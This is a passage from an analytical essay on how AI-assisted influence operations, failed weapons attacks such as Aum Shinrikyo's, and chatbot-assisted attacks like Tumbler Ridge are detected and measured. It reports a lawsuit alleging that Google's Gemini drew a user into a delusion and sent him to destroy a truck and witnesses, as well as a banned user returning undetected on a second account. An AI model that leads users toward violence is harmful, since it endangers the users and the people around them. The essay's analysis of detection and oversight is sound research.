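Anyone could have seen these mistakes, and a reader who looked up the food scientist would have become suspicious. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models. One operator also used it to write German-language posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise their activity in Russian. These uses were enough to lead OpenAI to the rest of the campaign.

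Both discoveries depended on operators using an American company's chatbot for part of their work, even though they had other tools. The discoveries are poor evidence about operators who avoid American companies' chatbots.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI judges the reach of such campaigns with a scale that Ben Nimmo introduced in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), when he was head of investigations at the social media analysis firm Graphika. He wanted investigators to be able to compare operations while they were still running. A "breakout" occurs when real users spread a message beyond the community where the operators planted it.

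| Category | How far the message has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese network used hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
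| 3 | It reaches new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before newspapers covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar that an Iranian operation had planted |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Senior US Democrats resigned after Russian hackers' theft of party emails led to their publication |

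The Burke Institute's operators posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, which rules out Category One. If only their own accounts had reacted, the campaign would be in Category Two. OpenAI places it at the lower end of Category Three because it saw some signs of a genuine audience. Most of the posts had few views, so the best sign may be the Telegram channels' follower counts, which were generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. These counts don't show how many followers are real or read the posts, so Category Two would also be defensible. The campaign would have reached Category Four if a newspaper or broadcaster had repeated its claims, but OpenAI mentions none that did.

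The scale records how far an operation spreads, and Nimmo says it does not measure changed opinions. He thinks investigators can't measure those while an operation is under way, but can at least see whether a message has reached people. His Category Six, a high rating, includes an operation that achieved very little. In May 2016, a Russian organisation secretly arranged two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people at one of them to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. The rating makes sense for an investigator who finds such a plan in advance and has to decide how urgent it is, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge what the operation had changed.

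### What low engagement can hide

Companies that expose a campaign often report that it drew few likes, shares or comments. Whether this shows that the campaign failed depends partly on how many people saw it. OpenAI found no YouTube video from the Takaichi campaign with more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. Those posts can't have persuaded many people, although the platforms may have removed others that did better. But a post with 100,000 views and no comments may have persuaded some of the people who saw it.

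Low averages can also hide a few successes. According to one of the Chinese user's reports, a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. The report has no information about who read those posts.

In another case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Audience size therefore probably mattered far more than the wording.

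An operation may also reach people through news outlets instead of social media. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI investigated a user, probably in Russia, whose articles appeared on African news websites. Many carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because real news outlets had published its work, even though its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

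Harassment does not need a large audience. The Chinese user's reports describe sending a pro-Taiwan account terrorist images in private messages and filing thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints but found that X had restricted the account. Other reports claimed that critics had posted less or given up. An investigator would miss all of this by counting likes. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral better than those that do not need wide exposure.

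### Romania's annulled vote

In Romania the engagement was enormous, but people still disagree about its effect. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. A poll three weeks earlier had put him at 1%, according to *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, Observator News' summary of a Bloomberg analysis. The hashtag with his name received 73.2 million views on TikTok in seven days, or about eight for each of Romania's roughly nine million TikTok users.

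The authorities reacted within days. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence documents about a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing, and elected Nicușor Dan.

There was good evidence that something irregular had happened. Swissinfo's *What Romania's election turmoil reveals about TikTok's political influence* reports the findings of Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank that tracked TikTok during the campaign. Georgescu gained more supporting accounts in a few weeks than all the other candidates combined had gained in the whole year. His TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros, but he declared no spending.

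Establishing who was behind the campaign was harder. The released documents attributed the campaign to a "state actor", and Germany and the United States later named Russia, which denied involvement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Romania's election crisis* accepted that Russia was responsible but urged the authorities to prove that the campaign's Romanian organisers were connected to Russia. Prosecutors arrested Bogdan Peschir, a cryptocurrency trader who they say spent nearly a million dollars on TikTok in support of Georgescu. They suspect that he coordinated with a Russian operation. He says he enjoyed giving money to people who made videos and also happened to support Georgescu.

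The annulment is still disputed two years later. On 23 November 2026 the AUR, a nationalist opposition party, published a report of more than 400 pages attacking it. *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026) describes the report's accusations against the court, the secret services and the European Commission. The AUR has an obvious interest in discrediting all three.

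President Dan replied four days later that Russian influence was not the reason the court had annulled the election. Fakti.bg's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* lists the three reasons he gave: hidden funding, political advertising without the required labels, and manipulation of online platforms. He said TikTok had identified 27,000 coordinated accounts. He also said there was "very, very compelling evidence" of Russian influence, including on the day of the vote, but he has not published the report on it that he promised about a year and a half ago. Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, notes his later clarification that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment.

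That is consistent with the court's ruling. According to Observator News, the court objected to undeclared funding and to the "non-transparent" use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. It could find that the campaign broke election law without establishing who organised it or how many votes it changed. The ruling mentions AI, but most of the evidence that officials and Expert Forum have discussed concerns fake accounts and undeclared money, so Romania is a weak example of what AI in particular can do.

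The effect on voters remains unknown. Septimius Parvu of Expert Forum believes that many of Georgescu's voters wanted to punish the governing parties, although he can't say why they chose Georgescu. The court may have cancelled a result produced by the online campaign, a real protest vote that would have happened without it, or a mix of the two. The campaign would probably be in Category Six on the Breakout Scale because it led to a policy response, whether or not it won him the first round.

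The uncertainty has had a cost. Parvu says that the annulment spread Romanians' distrust of politicians to elections themselves.

### Why an election can't supply the answer

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether a campaign had raised a candidate's support from 50% to 50.5%, enough to decide a very close run-off. In an ideal experiment, they would randomly divide voters into two groups, show the campaign's posts to only one, and then ask everyone how they had voted.

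Chance alone will make the groups differ a little. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.505 × 0.495] / (0.505 − 0.50)² ≈ 157,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in people's votes. The denominator is the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect only shifts of about six percentage points or more.

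Even 157,000 people per group might be too few. If the posts reached only one in ten people in the exposed group, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones, an effect of 0.5 percentage points on those people would average 0.05 points across the group. Detecting that would take 15.7 million people per group, more than the total of about 9.4 million Romanians who voted in the annulled round.

The main problem is that nobody assigns voters to groups at random in a real election. TikTok shows political videos to people it predicts will watch them. If it showed Georgescu's videos mainly to people who were already angry with the government, those people would have voted for him more often than others even if the videos had changed nobody's mind. A larger sample would measure this difference more precisely but would not show whether the videos caused it.

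People who never opened TikTok may also have been influenced, since they could have heard about Georgescu from a cousin who had or from news reports about his sudden rise. Researchers could instead compare opinion before and after the campaign, but prices, debates and rival candidates also change opinions over the same weeks. They would also need a poll from before the campaign began, and Nimmo notes that investigators very seldom find an operation at its start. Wanless (2020) concludes in *On Disinformation* that an operation's effects are hard to measure even when evidence has exposed it.

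### When researchers decide who is exposed

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning exposure at random. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June and since revised) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. After the conversation, they rated the proposal again.

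Elite debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Volunteers were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

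Because these effects are large, the researchers could detect them with about a thousand conversations for each type of persuader. By the formula above, detecting a shift from 50% to 60% requires fewer than 400 people in each group.

The effects faded. When the researchers contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people had given about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI than after a neutral chat, and about 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. Several months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

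*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite that study, say an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. An opinion poll might therefore miss a campaign that got people to act, or overstate the effect of one that changed only what they told pollsters.

Other experiments suggest that exposing campaigns could be useful even when their effects can't be measured. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. Hackenburg and colleagues say that in earlier research, just labelling a message as AI-generated did not have this effect. People need to see the warning before the persuasive message, and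 readers of the Burke Institute's articles had no warning for 18 months.

### The case that most campaigns change little

Sceptics can point to many political campaigns that had little effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites an analysis of 49 field experiments that found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects. Those campaigns and advertisers could work openly, and a fake account with 827 followers will probably have even less effect.

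The experiments with AI don't refute this. Their participants were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation about policy, while a voter can scroll past a cartoon in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

This rough calculation rests on the generous assumption that each point of average attitude change becomes one extra vote per hundred people. To shift an election by half a point with the immediate effect of 12.9 points, an operation would have to hold such conversations with about 4% of voters just before they voted. With 9.4 million voters, as in Romania, that is about 360,000 people. If the conversations took place many months earlier and only the 1.9 points remained, it would need about 2.5 million. None of the campaigns that OpenAI described held conversations on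 anything near that scale.

The sceptics are therefore probably right about most of the campaigns that companies have exposed, which mainly posted comments and cartoons that few people saw. Their argument is weaker for operations that talk to people individually. One operator can run many AI conversations at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert operations have begun to hold them. These conversations would happen in private messages, with no public likes or shares for an investigator to count. The messaging company might notice the accounts, and so might the AI's provider, if there was one.

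## Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks: years before recognition

A successful nerve-gas attack fills hospitals within hours, but a failed one may leave only a bad smell. Between 1990 and 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried dozens of times to spread bacteria, toxins or nerve gas. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital. The sect had no help from AI, but its failures had to go through the same five steps before they could serve as a warning. The record is unusually full because police arrested most of the sect's leaders and some later described what they had done.

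### Releases that nobody noticed

Aum began in Tokyo in the 1980s as a yoga school. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to preach that the world was about to end. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this defeat seems to have turned the sect from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it.

*オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"; Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing imprisoned members, some of them on death row, in about 2008. The prison allowed interviews of an hour at most and no recordings, and the head of the biological programme would not talk. The interviewees were recalling events from 15 to 20 years earlier, so the figures they gave are rough.

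By their account, the sect made 20 to 40 releases in and around Tokyo between March and July 1990, using a liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin. The targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed the releases. The liquid was probably harmless, since a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms.

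In October 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect concluded that a raid was coming, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and removed the evidence. The arrests interrupted the biological programme until 1992, although the police had no idea that the sect was working on weapons.

Even after members of the sect were arrested in 1995, its failures attracted little study. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, says that apparently nobody had questioned key members in any detail about the biological programme before that research. The Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical programme because it had killed people.

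### The smell at Kameido

On 29 June 1993, five residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained to local environmental officials about a foul smell from Aum's eight-storey headquarters. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues reconstruct the days that followed in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (2004). On 30 June officials received 41 complaints, some about nausea and vomiting, and asked to inspect the building. The sect refused. The officials took air samples outside and found no obvious danger to health.

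The next day, neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and complaints rose to 118. Officials photographed the spraying, then collected and refrigerated some of the dark, oily fluid running down the outside wall. On 2 July Asahara gave in to the residents and agreed to stop and leave. When officials got inside two weeks later, they found an empty building with black stains on the walls.

The mist contained anthrax bacteria. Members later testified that they had hoped to cause an epidemic that would set off a world war and make Asahara ruler of the world.

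Officials had the sect's address, photographs of the release and a sample of the material, but they did not suspect that it was a weapon. Nobody ordered a test for bacteria, even though the sect was already suspected of abducting former members and opponents. In the computer intrusions, by contrast, victims often knew that something was wrong but not who was responsible.

Doctors had nothing to notice either, because the bacteria belonged to a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals, and it doesn't normally make healthy people ill. Japan recorded only four human cases of anthrax in the 1990s, so even a handful of patients from one neighbourhood would have stood out. Using this strain made the attack fail, and it also removed the sign that doctors were most likely to recognise. If the liquid had not smelled, the release would probably have gone as unnoticed as those of 1990.

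In the United States in 2001, by contrast, someone posted letters containing a deadly strain of anthrax, killing five people. Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, found that the first of the letters they traced had gone through a sorting office on 18 September. Health officials began identifying cases on 4 October, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*. Officials therefore recognised the disease after 16 days, compared with about two years at Kameido.

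### Six years in a refrigerator

Police learned about the anthrax only when they investigated the sect after the subway attack. Takahashi and colleagues write that the public did not find out until 23 May 1996, when Asahara appeared in court. That may be true of the Japanese public, but a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff statement of 31 October 1995, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, had already reported that sect members had confessed to the release.

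Nobody had tested the fluid. According to Science News' *Cult Anthrax*, the epidemiologist Hiroshi Takahashi learned that one sample was still in storage, and after long negotiations the local authorities agreed in November 1999 to give it to a laboratory. Keim, Smith and colleagues identified the vaccine strain by comparing the sample's DNA with a worldwide database of anthrax strains. They published the result in *Molecular Investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo Anthrax Release in Kameido, Japan* (2001), almost eight and a half years after the release.

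The method used to identify the exact strain did not exist in 1993, but a laboratory could probably have found anthrax without it. Keim's laboratory first grew the bacteria on ordinary culture plates, and by the next day some colonies looked like typical anthrax. A Tokyo laboratory could have done the same in July 1993 if someone had asked. Its staff might have hesitated over a weakened strain, but they would have had good reason to investigate further.

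It is less clear what people would have concluded from a positive test. Keim and colleagues judge that the release had "little possibility for endangering human life", so it was hardly a near-miss. Officials might have dismissed Aum as incompetent, or they might have suspected a rehearsal. Paul Keim told Science News that the sect could have been testing its equipment with a harmless substitute, or that its scientists may have been too frightened of Asahara to admit they had no deadly strain. Two former members instead told Danzig's team that the sect knew it had a vaccine strain but believed its head of biology had made it lethal.

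None of these explanations should have reassured anyone, because whatever was in the mist, a rich organisation with trained scientists was at least preparing to kill large numbers of people. In the same month, July 1993, the sect's chemist made his first sarin.

### What the sect learned before Matsumoto

The sect first tried to kill with sarin in November and December 1993, in two attacks on the leader of a rival Buddhist organisation. During the second attack, its truck caught fire and the attackers fled. One of them needed emergency treatment for sarin poisoning. Danzig and colleagues do not mention anyone outside the sect noticing either attack.

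The accident convinced many people in the sect that sarin worked, and they built a better truck. Like the PaperCut attacker, who sorted failed intrusions by cause, they could study a failure that their opponents didn't know about.

The sect used the new truck on 27 June 1994 in Matsumoto, a city about 100 miles west of Tokyo, to attack three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against it. The gas drifted into nearby homes and killed seven people, and an eighth victim died in 2008. Danzig and colleagues say the judges were unharmed, while the Senate staff say all three fell ill and had to postpone the ruling. It is hard to call this attack a failure, although it was small compared with what the sect intended.

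The attack was noticed that night, when residents collapsed, and investigators identified sarin within a week. But the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kōno and were not looking at Aum. Kōno lived next to the car park where the sect had released the gas, which had left his wife in a coma. He kept chemicals at home, and the theory was that he had accidentally produced the gas while mixing weedkiller. The Senate staff point out that nobody could have made sarin from the chemicals he had, and that witnesses had seen people in a vehicle releasing some kind of gas.

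### The nine months before Tokyo

Much of the evidence against Aum was available before the subway attack. On 9 July 1994, twelve days after Matsumoto, a strong smell spread from the sect's compound at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji. Police came but did not pursue the matter after the sect refused to let them in. After another leak in November, police took soil from just outside the compound. It contained a chemical that Danzig and colleagues describe as definite evidence of sarin production. The finding became national news on 1 January 1995. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* records that newspapers also linked the sect to Matsumoto, but Aum denied all the allegations.

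That same month Kyle Olson, an American analyst outside government, concluded that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and that their next target would be the Tokyo subway. He did not name Aum. The forecast was very good, but the Senate staff chose it after the subway attack, and they don't say how many other analysts made forecasts that were wrong.

The police still did not act, partly because making poison gas was not a crime in Japan. Danzig and colleagues explain that the police had to connect the sect with a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. A lawyer who represented the sect's victims also blames poor information sharing between different prefectures' police forces, the diversion of police by the Kobe earthquake in January, and their reluctance to investigate a religious organisation. His group says that two months before the Matsumoto attack, it told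 one force about Asahara's sermons on sarin. He is not a neutral witness, but Matsumoto and Kamikuishiki are in different prefectures, which supports his account.

An ordinary crime finally gave the police a chance to act. On 28 February, sect members abducted a man whose sister belonged to the sect, and a fingerprint identified one of the abductors. Police planned to raid the sect's buildings on 22 March. The sect found out and attacked the subway on 20 March, on lines that served the district where the police had their headquarters. On 15 March it had left three cases of what it believed was botulinum toxin in a station in that district, and again nobody had fallen ill.

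The public learned about the sarin from the news report of 1 January, but Aum also learned from it that the police were close. The sect spent two months destroying chemicals and hiding equipment, which made a later search less likely to find them. Because it had destroyed its stock, it had to rush a new batch for the subway attack. That batch was about half as pure as the sarin used at Matsumoto, so the report may have saved many lives.

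Other interruptions had similar effects. After the complaints at Kameido, the sect moved its anthrax work to the countryside. The smell at Kamikuishiki in July 1994 apparently frightened it into dismantling the Matsumoto truck, its only tested means of spreading sarin. Danzig and colleagues call the police's pursuit of Aum lax but conclude that even occasional investigations considerably delayed its weapons work. Officials could therefore slow the sect without understanding what they had found, although they did not stop it.

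### Salad bars in Oregon and a leak in Sverdlovsk

In September 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who lived in a commune near the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. They were testing a way to keep voters at home during the county elections in November. Investigators counted 751 cases of illness, and nobody died. The commune did not go on to poison voters at the election, so the plot failed to achieve its political aim.

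Health officials detected the outbreak within about a week and investigated it thoroughly, but they thought restaurant workers had probably spread the bacteria by accident, because food poisoning is common and nobody had claimed responsibility. James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, publicly accused the commune in February 1985, but he had only circumstantial evidence. That September, Rajneesh fell out with his closest aides and accused them of the attack. Police then searched the commune's laboratory and found a matching strain. As at Kameido, investigators learned of the attack from people inside the group, and they could confirm it because someone had kept bacteria from the original outbreak.

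The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, was an accident at a military laboratory. Johnston's Archive's *Review of Fall 2001 Anthrax Bioattacks* puts the death toll at 68 or more. The leak happened on 2 April 1979, and local doctors had diagnosed anthrax by about 10 April, so almost all of the delay was in disclosure. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes.

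Soviet émigrés and the US government alleged a leak within about a year but could not prove it. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. This evidence was published 15 years after the leak, though doctors and relatives could have supplied it in the first month.

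In the table below, every delay runs from the event itself.

| | Trace | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's toxin releases, 1990 | None known outside the sect | At least 5 years | At least 5 years | At least 5 years | After the Tokyo attack |
| Kameido, 1993 | Same day | Smell the same day, anthrax about 2 years | Source of the smell within a day, anthrax attack about 2 years | 2 years 4 months in the US, almost 3 years in Japan | After the Tokyo attack |
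| Matsumoto, 1994 | Same night | Same night | About 9 months, after police had suspected the wrong man | Attack at once, evidence against Aum about 6 months | One analyst about 6 months, most others after the Tokyo attack |
| The Dalles, 1984 | Within days | Outbreak about a week, crime about a year | About a year | About a year | No clear date, detailed medical account 13 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Within days | About a week | Suspicion within a year, published proof 15 years | 13 years | 13 to 15 years |

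The recognition column involves the most judgement, because no document records the day people understood what an event meant. The exact date matters little for Aum. Anything officials learned from the Kameido attack came after the Tokyo subway attack, so the warning window was zero.

### How far these cases apply today

The laboratory work would now be much faster, because a laboratory can sequence a bacterium's genome in days and compare it with large collections. A sample like the one from Kameido would no longer need a specialist in Arizona with a rare database. *Genotyping of Bacillus anthracis strains* argues that institutions around the world should type the strains they hold and share the results, which would help investigators trace where an attacker got a culture. Japan has also changed its law, banning the production and possession of sarin in April 1995. Danzig and colleagues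 think that a plant as large as Aum's would now be more likely to attract police attention, but that a group could still hide small-scale work.

Faster sequencing would not have helped much at Kameido, because nobody tested the sample for more than six years. Investigators in Oregon did test their samples, but they still blamed poor hygiene for an outbreak that was deliberate. At Sverdlovsk, doctors had the right diagnosis in about a week, but the state suppressed it. Those delays came from a lack of suspicion and from secrecy, and modern surveillance shortens them only if somebody sends a strange sample to a laboratory and is free to publish the result.

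These cases are also a biased selection. People know about Kameido because the same sect later killed people in Tokyo and its members confessed. If Aum had broken up in 1994, someone would probably have thrown away the sample, and the incident would still be known only as a complaint about a smell. Even now, according to *Anthrax revisited*, the Japanese authorities have uncovered only a small part of the sect's programme.

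Bleek takes from Aum the lesson that failed attacks may be "harbingers" of more successful ones, which is sensible advice for police who have discovered a group that is still trying. But the historical record can overstate how often failure leads to success, because some failures are discovered only after a later attack succeeds. Suppose twenty groups try to make a weapon and fail, and one of them succeeds years later. Investigators then uncover that group's earlier failures and never hear about the other nineteen groups. In the record, every group that failed later succeeded, although the true proportion was one in twenty.

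The same gap makes it impossible to calculate from these cases how often a failed weapons attempt goes unnoticed. If a group releases a harmless, odourless liquid, gives up and never tells anyone, historians have nothing to count. Aum released such a liquid 20 to 40 times in 1990, and outsiders know about it only because the sect kept trying.

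## Weapons attempts with an AI's help: where a failure could show

Aum Shinrikyo relied on its own scientists, but someone planning an attack today may start by asking a chatbot, and the chatbot's provider then has a record of the plan before the person buys anything. An attempt to make and use a weapon can fail at any of four stages: asking how to do it, buying the materials, making the weapon, and releasing or detonating it. The provider may notice the questions, and a supplier may notice the order. Relatives, neighbours or informants may notice the work, and hospitals may notice the victims.

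### What attackers asked chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT in his planning (Fortune, 2025). They had found questions in his searches about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity (Carrier Management, 2025). Many people with harmless plans ask whether fireworks are legal, so a provider would have had trouble picking him out from that question alone.

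On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he had asked an AI chat application about explosives that January. Investigators cited the application's records after the bombing. The department does not name the application or say whether its provider had noticed anything.

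The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites a research network that has documented at least five attackers, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, who consulted chatbots beforehand. Britain's Southport Inquiry, set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, heard of more than 30 cases involving eleven AI models and over 70 deaths, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. That summary gets the month of one attack wrong, so its figures need confirmation. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told the inquiry that the number was unsurprising because so many people use ChatGPT. This is a fair point, since an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have managed just as well with a search engine.

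These lists also consist mainly of attacks that took place. Police search a person's phone after an attack, but they have no reason to search the phone of someone who asked the same questions and lost interest, or who gave up when the chatbot refused to help. When a refusal ends an attempt at this first stage, the only trace may be a conversation on the provider's computers. Tech Against Terrorism, a think tank, reportedly found that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models.

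Relatives revealed two alleged attempts that had failed. In one case, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, became violently ill in the summer of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that in September he found a handwritten list of substances and doses, with a reminder to clear the ChatGPT conversations. He went to the police, who arrested his wife. The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reports an officer's claim that she had asked ChatGPT about poisons. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, and the husband is suing OpenAI. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to investigators, but its statement does not show that it noticed anything before the husband did.

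In the other case, the family of Jonathan Gavalas alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini drew him into a delusion and sent him to Miami International Airport on 29 September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, so he did nothing, and he killed himself soon afterwards. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play. If the family is right, this was a near-miss, but anyone at the airport would have seen only a man arrive and leave. The public learned of it because he died and his family sued.

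| Case | Who noticed first | When the AI use came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Bystanders, when the vehicle exploded | Within a week of the explosion |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Bystanders, when the bomb exploded | Within three weeks of the bombing |
| Charlotte, summer 2025 (alleged) | The husband | After he had fallen ill |
| Miami, September 2025 (alleged) | Nobody, as far as is known | After Gavalas's death |
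| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | OpenAI, eight months before the shooting | To OpenAI in June 2025, to police after the shooting |

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school.

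In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirms that the company banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who closed it. OpenAI did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

It is less certain what OpenAI's employees recommended. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the suspect had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province's allegations, which no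 court has tested, go further than the newspaper's report. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province alleges the reviewers judged the suspect a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders declined.

The conversations could help settle the matter, but OpenAI has given them only to the police. The provincial privacy commissioner asked for information about them in February, opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI is challenging in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The magazine Mother Jones has published what it says are extracts. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, the magazine claims that the shooter had discussed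 attacking a famous shopping mall. If that is true, she had named a real target, although not the one she later attacked.

After she was banned from ChatGPT, she returned with a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned her, over a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees, and that posts attributed to her on a website about gore described an addiction to violent content. A police officer with all of this information would have had more reason to worry than any one company did.

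British Columbia says in its lawsuit that a single phone call could have prevented the shooting. That may be true, since officers could have visited the family and asked about guns. But a referral in June 2025 would have reached police eight months before the shooting, perhaps with no date and the wrong target, and nobody can know what they would have done.

### The rule for telling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if their conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share data with authorities to protect the public.

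An invented example shows why a provider can't simply report everyone its software flags. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. The software flags 90 of the 100, and also flags one in every 10,000 of the other users by mistake. The share of flagged users who are really planning an attack is then

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

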